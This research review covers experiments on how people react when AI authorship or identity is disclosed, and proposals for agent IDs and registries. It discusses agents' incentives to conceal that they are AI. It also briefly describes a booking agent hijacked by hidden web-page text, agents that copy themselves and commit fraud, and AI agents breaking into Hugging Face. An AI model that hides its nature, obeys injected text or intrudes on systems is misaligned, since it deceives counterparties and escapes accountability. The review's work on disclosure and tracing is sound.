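People are particularly trusting when a message doesn't disclose whether AI wrote it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback, and ChatGPT had written all four. Some participants were told that Alex had written the email, some that a chatbot had, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about its origin, as in ordinary life. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity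 and intelligence. On a scale centred on zero, Alex scored 0.43 among people told nothing and 0.39 among those told that Alex had written the email, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Alex scored −0.94 among those told that a chatbot had written it.

Participants who were told that the email could be either gave Alex 0.13. Zhu and Molnar treat this score as a weighted average of the "human" and "AI" scores and work out the weight:

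(0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 19%

People who had just been reminded about chatbots thus acted as if there were a one-in-five chance that Alex had used one. Yet 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment seven months later gave the same result, with 654 people and messages such as a dating profile and an apology by text. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. Molnar told Dolan that people who use AI to write look bad only if they admit it, and asked why they would.

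Both experiments used imagined situations in which a person sent the message. They did not test how a hotel clerk reacts to an agent that writes on its own, and a clerk who gets hundreds of automated enquiries may be warier. Website operators are certainly less trusting than these readers, since many already look for automated visitors. Silence is therefore likely to help an agent more when it writes to people than when it visits websites.

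Labels on some messages can make the unlabelled ones more believable. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand, 2020) found that when some false news headlines carried a warning, readers judged the false headlines without one to be more accurate than did readers who saw no warnings at all. The study did not test AI labels, but the same logic applies to them. Suppose AI writes 40 of every 100 emails and 30 of those carry a label. AI wrote only 10 of the remaining 70, so a careful reader should lower their estimate of the chance that AI wrote an unlabelled email from 40% to about 14%. The reader is right to trust unlabelled emails more, but this also helps the 10 senders who hid their use of AI.

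### When people have to prove that they are human

If receivers do become suspicious and would rather deal with people, people gain by showing that they are human. Under the unravelling argument, they will then prove it, while agents will say nothing. Receivers will be able to recognise agents by their silence, but the burden of proof will fall on people.

Suppose that a forum post brings its writer attention worth €1 if readers know that a person wrote it, and nothing if they know that an AI did. If they can't tell, the value depends on the share of such posts that people write. Proving that you are human costs €0.20 per post. When AI writes one post in ten, a person gets €0.90 without proof and €0.80 after paying for it, so nobody has a reason to pay first. When AI writes three in ten, a person without proof gets only €0.70 and does better by paying. Each person who pays raises the share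 of AI posts among the rest, so the others follow. Everyone who can prove their humanity ends up with €0.80. The agents spend nothing on proof but also get no attention. If they had identified themselves, people would have kept the full €1.

People who can't get the proof do much worse. If a tenth of the people on the forum can't get it, 7 of every 100 posts come from people without proof and 30 come from AI. Each post by a person without proof then earns about €0.19.

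Several groups have proposed or built systems for this kind of proof, known as proof of personhood. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain et al., 2024) proposes that a trusted institution, such as a government, issue at most one credential to each person. Holders could prove to a website that they have one without revealing their names. World, launched in 2023 as Worldcoin, photographs people's irises to prevent anyone from enrolling twice. Both approaches require people to enrol, keep a credential safe and trust whoever issues it. Because an owner can lend the credential to an agent, it shows a site that a person stands behind the account but not that the person wrote the message. The limit of one per person still makes it harder to run a thousand fake accounts.

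Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks on agents for more consequential actions, and point out that people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Applying the same rule to proof of personhood would reduce the burden on people. A site might ask for proof before someone buys forty concert tickets, but not before they read a page.

The roles are reversed where agents are welcome. A shop that wants orders from agents gives them a reason to identify themselves, and its human customers don't need to prove they are human. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists among the assumptions behind unravelling that quality runs along a single scale from worse to better, but websites have no common scale for ranking visitors.

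### What a mandate can add

A legal duty to disclose helps when receivers misread silence or when one party's silence harms others. It adds little when senders stay silent only because of the cost of disclosing and receivers understand this, since receivers already treat silent senders as low quality on average. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, a mandate would make the lowest-quality fifth of senders pay to reveal differences among themselves. Dranove and Jin cite Jovanovic's finding that a mandate is excessive in this case.

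The case for a mandate is much stronger when receivers are too trusting. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants, for example, have usually not displayed their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to. Policymakers could instead teach people what silence means, a cheaper option recommended in a column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy. But the receivers Jin and colleagues studied needed repeated feedback to learn this, and someone who reads an email rarely finds out whether an AI wrote it. Advice alone may therefore not make people suspicious enough.

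A mandate can also force companies to disclose facts that would hurt their whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this industry-wide harm to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others. AI operators could have a similar reason not to publish how often their agents make costly mistakes. Even an operator with a better record than its rivals might lose customers who had not known that agents made such mistakes.

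If agents on the forum had a duty to identify themselves, people would not have to prove that they are human. Labelling a post is probably less work than enrolling a person, and the duty would put the burden on those who caused the problem. It would work only if most agents obeyed it, because otherwise people would still need the proof.

A company that must disclose everything it knows may choose to know less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects. A rule that operators must disclose any faults they find in their agents could also discourage testing. Requiring every agent to carry an ID avoids this problem, because an operator cannot escape the duty by staying ignorant.

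The more widely operators obey a labelling rule, the more an agent gains by breaking it. If 39 of the 40 AI-written emails carry a label, a careful reader should put the chance that an unlabelled email came from an AI below 2%. The one agent that ignored the rule then gets almost the same trust as a person. Someone therefore has to keep looking for hidden agents even when nearly all agents disclose.

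## What an AI loses by being known as an AI

An AI agent has a reason to hide what it is only if people treat it worse once they know. Researchers have measured this disclosure penalty in sales calls, job interviews, bargaining games, fundraising letters and short stories. In one experiment, disclosure cut a chatbot's sales by four fifths. In others the penalty was a few per cent, and in a handful disclosure made no difference or helped.

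The results vary partly because the experiments cover two kinds of disclosure. In some, an AI discloses that it is an AI, as a chatbot might when it phones a customer, while in others a person discloses that they used AI, as a designer might after using it to draw a logo. The booking agent that emails a hotel would be making the first kind of disclosure, but most of the experiments study the second.

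### Sales calls

The largest penalty comes from the oldest experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which would leave it selling a little less than an inexperienced worker.

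Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were shorter. They thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was no less competent. The penalty was smaller among customers with experience of AI and when the chatbot identified itself late in the call. Late disclosure protects sales partly by keeping the information from customers while they decide.

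These chatbots predate ChatGPT and the agents built on similar models, so the 79.7% figure is a poor guide to what an agent would lose today.

### Job interviews

In a more recent field test, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign applicants for real jobs to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent, called Anna, told applicants at the start of each interview that it was an AI, according to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI in hiring.

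AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had forecast that the AI would do worse. Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who could choose picked the AI, possibly for convenience. They did so even though technical glitches disrupted about 7% of AI interviews.

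The experiment had no group with an undisclosed AI interviewer, so it cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. It does show that any penalty from disclosure was too small to cancel the benefits of the AI interview. The offer figures include everyone assigned to the AI, even those who quit when they learned what it was. Applicants also had more reason to stay than Luo's customers, because they wanted a job from the firm, while someone who gets a sales call can hang up and lose nothing.

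Surveys suggest a greater loss. In a survey by the hiring firm Greenhouse, about 38% of candidates said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview (Fortune, 2026). But people often describe their past decisions inaccurately, and the survey had no comparable figure for human interviews. *Better Together* (2025) describes a field experiment in which only about 25% of invited applicants completed an AI interview. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and the comparison group had no such interview, so the length may have put people off more than the AI did.

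### Games played for money

Laboratory games allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can change only who makes a decision. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games online for real money. ChatGPT could decide for one player in each pair, who still received the winnings, much as an agent's principal would. In the groups where the use of ChatGPT was visible, the other player stated what they would do if a person was deciding and what they would do if ChatGPT was.

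| What the other player does | Facing a person's decision | Facing ChatGPT's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over money in the hope of a return (trust game) | 74% | 62% |
| Returns money after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates when defecting would pay more (prisoner's dilemma) | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates when it pays only if both do (stag hunt) | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular of five answers in order to match | 69% | 60% |
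| Offers a share of 10 (ultimatum game) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The penalty appeared in every game, but it was far smaller than in the sales calls. It disappeared when players could not tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, because they then behaved as if they faced a person, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. This fits the earlier evidence that people are too trusting when the other side does not disclose what it is. Players handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other side would not know and 38% when it would, so the prospect of a penalty reduced their use of it only slightly.

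*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, and found that people penalized the AI when making offers but not when responding to them. In March 2026, 78 participants at the University of Osaka played ten rounds of a game in which two sides take turns proposing a split of 100 points, and delay shrinks what both receive. Participants opened by offering 41.7 points to a person and 38.2 to the AI, about 8% less. They accepted 86.0% of the AI's unequal opening offers and 85.3% of those from people.

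In another group, the AI's points could end up as a different participant's pay. Participants in this group accepted more of the AI's unequal offers (97.6%), but their opening offers to it stayed at 38.3 points. An agent might get better treatment by making clear that it acts for a customer. The evidence for this is thin. Each group had 26 people, and the instructions said only that a participant's own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so participants had to work out that their choices could affect someone else's pay.

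People can also become less cooperative when they know that the other people in their group might consult an AI. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports an online experiment run in April 2026 with members of the University of Bonn's participant pool. It compared 161 people who were not allowed to use AI themselves: 81 knew that nobody in their group of four could use it, and 80 knew that some of the others might. Each person could keep 20 tokens or put some into a pot that benefited the whole group. Contributions averaged 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might, which is 22% lower. In a game where the group's result depended on its least hard-working member, effort was 18% lower when others might use AI, although the researchers had predicted it would be higher. Both differences were only just statistically significant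 by the usual standard.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dvorak and colleagues, whose players did not react to the mere possibility of AI. One difference is that Dvorak's players could all hand their decisions to ChatGPT when their turn came, or knew that it might take over for them. The Bonn participants faced a ban that did not apply to everyone, and some may have been reacting to the unequal rules.

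### When a person admits to using AI

Most of the remaining evidence concerns people who use AI as a tool. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it, did not prevent the loss of trust.

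Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Whether hiding it preserves more trust than admitting it therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as an admission does, hiding preserves more trust on average as long as that chance is below one half.

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attribute the penalty to three concerns. When someone discloses using AI, others think that such work isn't normally done that way, that the person put in little effort, and that the result doesn't reflect the person's own judgement. In an experiment with invented scenarios, disclosure lowered ratings on all three, and trust fell with them. The concern about effort makes little sense for an agent, because people don't expect a booking program to work hard. Customers in Luo's study marked the chatbot down because they thought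 it knew and cared too little. Making it respectable for people to use AI may therefore do little to reduce the penalty for an agent that deals with strangers.

Creative writing has the largest body of evidence. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated a piece of writing after being told that a person or an AI had written it. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The text was the same under either label, so its quality cannot explain the difference. The penalty was just as large for work that readers believed a person had written with the help of AI. Giving the AI a human character, presenting the work as a collaboration and other changes did not reliably reduce the penalty.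 Readers mainly found the work less authentic.

When disclosure lowers a rating by 6.2%, sales or donations can fall by more. *AI helps until you say it does* (Niu, Wang and colleagues) tested fundraising letters written by a person or by AI, including some that the other then edited. When readers did not know about the AI, all the letters raised donations by similar amounts. Disclosure removed that gain, even for letters that a person had written and AI had only edited.

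The amount of detail in a disclosure may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes an experiment in which 40 people read news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed version, while readers checked sources more often with either disclosure. If this holds in larger samples, a short label could make readers more careful without making them trust the publisher less.

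### Labels on advertisements and car reviews

Disclosure has also helped. In *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, He, Huang and Meng placed shampoo advertisements on Weibo, a Chinese social network, in June and July 2023. Each post reached about 48,000 people. A line at the top crediting ChatGPT with the text raised responses by 48.1%, and a line crediting both a person and ChatGPT raised them by 30.6%. Most of the increase came from people clicking to read the rest of the post. Likes showed no such pattern. ChatGPT was still new, and curiosity about it may explain most of the effect. Only 82 of the 435 posts carried a label, because Weibo banned such labels a few days into the experiment.

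He and colleagues also asked 1,055 people to score the advertisements. Crediting ChatGPT raised the average score by 2.96%, but crediting a human writer raised it by 4.17%. People seem to have liked being told who wrote the text, whoever it was. Once every advertisement had a label, those by ChatGPT scored about the same as those by people. When compared with the negative findings, this result is best read as showing no penalty for AI rather than a preference for it.

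Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a larger field experiment for *When AI Disclosure Backfires* and found that the same label can help at one stage of a purchase and hurt at the next. Working with an online car marketplace in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025, they randomly assigned 152,634 users to see either no summary of a car's reviews or one of six versions that differed in content and label.

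| Content of the summary | Label | Users | Requests for a dealer appointment | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | None | 21,153 | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 21,722 | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 21,807 | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 22,571 | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 21,830 | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 21,824 | 1,905 | 110 |
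| Strengths only | AI | 21,727 | 1,768 | 87 |

When the summary covered strengths and weaknesses, the AI label raised appointment requests by about 19% per user and cut purchases by about 48%, compared with the same summary without a label. But very few people bought a car, with 70 purchases in one group and 38 in the other, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 65%. When the summary listed only strengths, the AI label reduced appointment requests. Choi and colleagues say that it also raised purchases, but the two groups made 87 and 85 purchases, which is no real difference.

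Their explanation is that shoppers believed an AI had worked through a great many reviews, which made both the praise and the criticism more convincing. The praise was enough to get people to a dealer, but the criticism weighed more heavily when they were about to spend around $62,000. The pattern was stronger for cars with more reviews, as this explanation predicts. If it is right, the label reduced sales because people trusted the AI. But the human-editor label was associated with more purchases, so the explanation also requires that shoppers saw an editor's criticism as less thorough.

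### Whether the penalty fades with familiarity

The 79.7% of 2019 and the 8% of 2026 can't show whether the penalty is shrinking, because the first concerns purchases after an unwanted phone call and the second concerns opening offers in a game. Only the same experiment, repeated over several years, could show a trend. Raj and colleagues came closest, with work that ran from March 2023 to June 2024 and found a penalty throughout. But fifteen months is a short time, and the latest of those results is more than two years old.

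Evidence is mixed on whether people with more AI experience penalize AI less. Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers who had used AI before. Dvorak and colleagues found that experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference, and Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among frequent users. In Osaka, 86% of participants used ChatGPT regularly, yet participants as a whole still offered the AI less. These comparisons can't establish how a person's response changes with experience, because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't in other ways.

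Familiarity with AI in general is also different from experience with a particular agent. A hotel that has taken 200 trouble-free bookings from one travel assistant has good reason to trust its next booking. Most of the experiments gave people no such record. Dvorak's players never learned how a round turned out, and Dvorak and colleagues note that misconceptions about AI might disappear with repeated dealings. An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt this. As Atella-Suri and Kube recount, people in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with bots. They cooperated more with the bots than with other people, but this advantage disappeared when they knew they were playing a bot.

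In an article published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann leave open whether the penalty will fade. Their theory suggests that it may fade unevenly. As AI becomes common, using it will seem more normal, but people may still suspect that a colleague who uses it is making less effort.

### When every rival has to disclose

Nearly all these experiments compare a disclosed AI with a person or with something unlabelled. An agent that discloses voluntarily faces the same comparison, because its rivals can stay silent. If all agents had to disclose, people would often be choosing between one labelled agent and another.

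Suppose two travel assistants have 100 customers each, and one starts telling hotels that it is an AI. Some hotels respond badly, and it loses 20 customers. Fifteen switch to the other assistant, which doesn't disclose, and five give up on AI assistants. If both had to disclose, the fifteen would gain nothing by switching, and each assistant would lose only five customers. A company might therefore support a rule requiring disclosure even if it would never disclose voluntarily.

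How much of a measured penalty would disappear in this way depends on where the lost business went. In Luo's experiment, customers who refused to buy had no undisclosed chatbot to switch to, so requiring every chatbot to disclose might not have brought many of those sales back. The car experiment assigned labels to users, not cars, so a user who saw an AI label on one car would have seen it on the others too. Purchases still fell. Buyers could have gone to another website, but switching to unlabelled cars on the same site cannot explain the loss.

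A general duty to disclose doesn't remove human competitors either. If customers can choose between a human travel agent and an AI one, labeling every AI will lead some of them to choose the human. That part of the penalty could even grow, because customers would find it easier to tell which agents were AIs.

### When the penalty is a mistake

Some penalties are errors and others are sensible reactions to useful information. Dvorak's games let us distinguish them because the researchers know what ChatGPT did in each one. In the stag hunt, it always cooperated. A player who refused to cooperate with it earned 5 instead of 8 and cut the other side's earnings from 8 to 1, so distrust hurt both sides. In the trust game, ChatGPT often returned little of the money it received, so players had good reason to be wary of it.

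In a third case, the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT also always cooperated. A player who defected against it earned 8 instead of 5, while the person ChatGPT played for got 1 instead of 5. If people learn that agents reliably cooperate, this sort of penalty could grow.

A belief that is correct about one AI can be wrong about another. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on their shared-pot game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 runs. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and everything in 54. A participant who expected a smaller contribution from someone advised by AI would usually have been right about ChatGPT and often wrong about Gemini. The label "AI" alone doesn't distinguish between them, so a reliable agent loses trust because of how other AIs behave. It could avoid some of that loss by disclosing more, such as which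 system it runs on or how it has behaved before.

Sales figures are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues attribute the lost purchases to bias against a competent machine. But a purchase is only evidence that the seller gained, and some of the people who declined may have been better off without the product. Shoppers who took a car's weaknesses more seriously because an AI had summarised them may also have benefited. Readers who mark down an identical piece of fiction because it is attributed to an AI are making a mistake if they care only about the words, but not if they also care that a person meant them.

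An agent that is penalized for being known as an AI has the same reason to hide it whether the penalty is mistaken or deserved, and a fine for hiding would have to outweigh the penalty in either case. The remedies differ, however. Dvorak and colleagues recommend independent, rigorous testing alongside disclosure. Good test results would help an agent that people wrongly distrust, but not one that returns too little of the money people entrust to it. Compensating agents for every lost sale would help both, but it would also pay some sellers for losing customers who were right to walk away.

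## Disclosing who is behind an agent

People treat an agent that discloses only that it is an AI as they treat AIs in general. An agent ID can give a counterparty more information, such as which company runs the agent and how to trace its principal if something goes wrong. The main designs differ in who learns the principal's name and when. None looks expensive for an established company to use, though almost nobody has published a cost estimate. An operator with bad intentions can usually leave the ID off.

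### What an ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* divides an ID into an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot means roughly one user's session. The attributes are facts about that instance that might matter to a counterparty, such as the deployer's name, a safety certificate or a record of past incidents. An aircraft's tail number similarly identifies a single plane and lets an inspector look up its maintenance history.

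The ID refers to a session because two sessions with the same product can behave differently. Suppose hidden text on a web page hijacks one customer's booking agent, which then floods the travel site with malformed requests. The site can block the agent, but it can move on to other sites. If the agent carries an ID, the site can tell the start-up which session has gone wrong, and the start-up can shut down that session without interrupting its other customers.

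When an agent creates other agents, each new agent's ID also needs to point back to the agent that created it. In one of the proposal's examples, a scammer's agent starts several more, some of them on other companies' systems, to make fraudulent phone calls. With these links, investigators can follow the chain back to the scammer. But a user can break the chain by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand.

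### From issue to check

When a customer opens a session, the start-up creates a session ID and signs it with a secret key. The agent sends the signed ID with its request, and the travel site checks the signature using the start-up's public key.

An attacker could alter the ID on its way to the site, for example to remove a past incident from it. The encrypted connections that websites already use prevent this. An attacker could also forge an ID in the start-up's name. The forgery would lack a valid signature, so the site would catch it as long as it had the start-up's real public key.

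An attacker can copy a signed ID and use it with a different agent, because the signature on the copy is still valid. The start-up therefore also has to bind the ID to the particular messages its agent sends. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests borrowing a method from C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other content came from. The method ties a signed record to one piece of content.

An ID can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because a signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its tests. Regular audits could catch such errors but would add to the cost.

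An ID does little for an agent's customer unless sites reward it. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes that sites limit how fast agents without IDs can make requests. The limit would hardly affect a customer's agent looking up one fare, but it would slow a reseller's agent trying to hold forty seats. Sites could also let agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, though this helps little if an agent can solve them. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an AI makes a large payment. Agents without IDs could still use a service under the proposal, which recommends IDs mainly for large payments and for contacting people.

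### One booking through a registry

Hadfield and colleagues describe a more detailed design, which came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. In the Lisbon example, the agent would first register with a third party, which would record the customer as the agent's principal. The registry could be a private company, since the design needs no new law or government body.

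The agent then gets a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which is a different code for each party it deals with. It might be K47 at the travel site and T92 at the hotel. Each business can recognise the agent when it returns, but the codes won't match if the two businesses compare their records.

The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which lists its model, the tests that model has been through, the company that provides the agent, and the principal. The profile records what the agent may do and who gave it that authority. It can also include details such as the agent's stated purpose. The agent decides whether a counterparty may see the profile.

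Checking is optional. For a €90 fare, the travel site might only confirm that K47 exists. For a €5,000 group booking, it might ask to see the customer's authorisation for the agent to spend that much, and refuse the booking if the agent won't show it. A neutral third party could hold the customer's name and, if the payment later proves fraudulent, release it only after due process of law.

Due process protects customers, but it also weakens the threat of exposure when the harm is small, because a court order could easily cost the site more than a €90 fare. The codes also make it harder for businesses to warn each other. If the travel site bans K47, the hotel can't tell that T92 is the same agent. The registry could pass on the complaint, but Hadfield and colleagues leave open whether it should.

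### Companies run by AIs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that tracing an agent to a person, which they call "thin" identity, solves only half of the problem. An agent's owner often cannot foresee or control what it does, so Arbel et al. want the law to be able to penalise the AI directly. That requires "thick" identity, a way to tell which AIs share a set of goals. If an agent makes seventeen copies of itself and one commits fraud, penalising a copy with different goals has no deterrent effect.

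Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An action would legally count as the company's only if it carried a certificate made with the company's secret key. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions, such as letting one copy compare fares and another spend up to $100. A public registry would list the owners, the matching public keys and the limits on each permission.

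Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop coherent goals over time. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so an AI manager has good reason to keep out AIs that would spend the company's assets on other goals. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money. A-corps do not exist yet, although Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to create this kind of company and that Delaware has introduced a similar proposal.

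An A-corp's owner is publicly named from the start, so the travel site needs no court order to find out whom to blame. But the site may still be unable to recover its losses. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners usually lose no more than they put into the company. If an A-corp has only €30 in its account, the site can usually recover no more than it could from the fraudster in the earlier example, who had only €30 that anyone could seize. Arbel and colleagues think counterparties may refuse to do risky business with an A-corp that seems unable to cover the damage.

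Refusing to deal with an agent protects only people who have a choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had one, and a deceptive agent can present false credentials. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to eventually require an A-corp for every AI that takes public-facing actions on its own.

### China's standard and its split registry

China has two separate schemes. On 26 June 2026 its market regulator published a seven-part national standard for connecting agents to one another. The standard covers subjects such as identity codes and is meant to bring all agents under a single identity framework, according to Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. State television said the standard would reduce development costs, but Cao reports no figure.

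He, Shan and colleagues (2026) built the other scheme, a national identity system, and describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The system splits the information that links an agent to a person between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, checks the customer's identity once, including their face. It then gives the State Information Center, a body under the economic planning agency, a reference number instead of a name. The Center links that number to the agent's public key, so neither body can identify the person behind an agent on its own.

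When the agent makes a booking, it can send the travel site a fresh proof that a verified person is behind it, which the site keeps. If there is a fraud, the site cannot look up the person's name itself. A legal authority has to order the Center to hand over the reference number, and then order the Ministry to match it to a person. Someone who stole either body's records would have only half of the link. By contrast, the registry in Hadfield and colleagues' design could hold both halves unless it stored some of the data elsewhere.

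The split gives little protection against the state, which controls both bodies. He and colleagues acknowledge that only law and policy guard against an improper trace, that the person traced isn't told, and that nobody can audit a whole trace without seeing both halves. They accept that a cryptographic system in which several parties must cooperate to reveal a name would resist abuse better. They consider a system like theirs appropriate only where courts can restrain the authority that does the tracing, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

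Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. A fraudster could pay someone to pass the face check once and then link any number of agents to that person. Repeating the face check for every agent would make this harder but would burden every honest user. Using the system is voluntary under current law. He and colleagues wrote before the system's public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they had no figures on cost or use.

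### Signed requests and other standards

The most practical work concerns signed web requests, which carry less identifying information than a full agent ID. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, but it can still change. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

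Each signed request includes the web address where the start-up publishes its keys, so the travel site can fetch them and check the signature. A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key published there, but not who they are, whether they are honest or whether the customer authorised the booking. The start-up could also abandon the address and set up another, which the draft is not designed to prevent. If someone steals a key, the start-up can remove it from the list, but sites may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies of the list.

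Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature, though this will be less true if most honest operators start signing.

Several related projects would add information to the signature:

- The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, describes a file in which an operator can list an agent's identity, its purpose, its keys and how many requests to expect from it.
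- A system called DNSid would tie each agent to an existing domain name. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that its developer, a division of a company that runs domain registries, has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body.
- Groups at the IETF's San Francisco meeting discussed how agents should prove delegated authority and leave a traceable record, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*. One question they discussed was when an identifier should refer to a piece of software and when to a particular running copy of it.

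Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that covers an agent from registration to retirement. Tools for identifying a running program are ready for use. OAuth, the usual way to let one service act for a user on another, can handle a single transfer of authority but not a long chain of agents. Organisations' practice is further behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. An organisation that can't tell its own agents apart will struggle to identify them to anyone else.

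In August, Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said that federal agencies had no common system for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). His office planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

### The cost of issuing, carrying and checking an ID

| Design | Issuing the ID | Carrying it | Checking it | Published estimate |
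|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID for each session | The deployer creates an ID and maintains the system card and incident records | Some text in each request | Verify a signature and read the attributes | None |
| Registry with pseudonyms | The agent registers and files a profile | A different code for each counterparty | Nothing, a quick confirmation or a query about the profile | None |
| A-corp | The owner forms a company and registers its keys | A certificate with each action | Look up the key and the limits on the agent's authority | 100 to 300 milliseconds per check |
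| China's split registry | One identity check per person and one link per agent | A fresh proof for each booking or other call that requires one | Verify the proof and store it | None |
| Signed web requests | The operator creates keys and publishes them at a web address | Computing and extra data for each request | Verify a signature, and sometimes fetch a key | None |

Arbel and colleagues give the only figure for the delay, which they expect but have not measured. For a booking that takes 30 requests, checking each one in turn would add 3 to 9 seconds, while checking once per visit would add at most 0.3 seconds. Meunier and Major similarly suggest that a site receiving signed requests could verify one signature and then issue a temporary pass for later requests. However, someone could steal the pass and use it.

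A delay that hardly matters for a booking could be a problem for short-lived agents. Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds, and a single registry check could take five to fifteen times that long. Such agents would have to use the ID of the agent that created them. China's system already allows this for agents that share connecting software, but no one can then tell from its records which agent acted.

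Nobody has published a monetary estimate for any of the five. Most of the expense probably comes from administration, such as keeping keys safe, recording incidents and correcting old entries. Signing may still be cheaper than the older way of being recognised, which is to send all requests from a dedicated block of network addresses. Meunier and Major say that buying such blocks is slow and expensive and requires specialists. He et al. have promised to report what people find hardest about linking agents in the Chinese system, though they warn that some of the data may stay secret.

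### What an ID would have added at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents took more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the agents had worked from many short-lived computing environments and had directed the attack through public online services. The company did not know which model the agents ran on, and it had reported the intrusion to the police.

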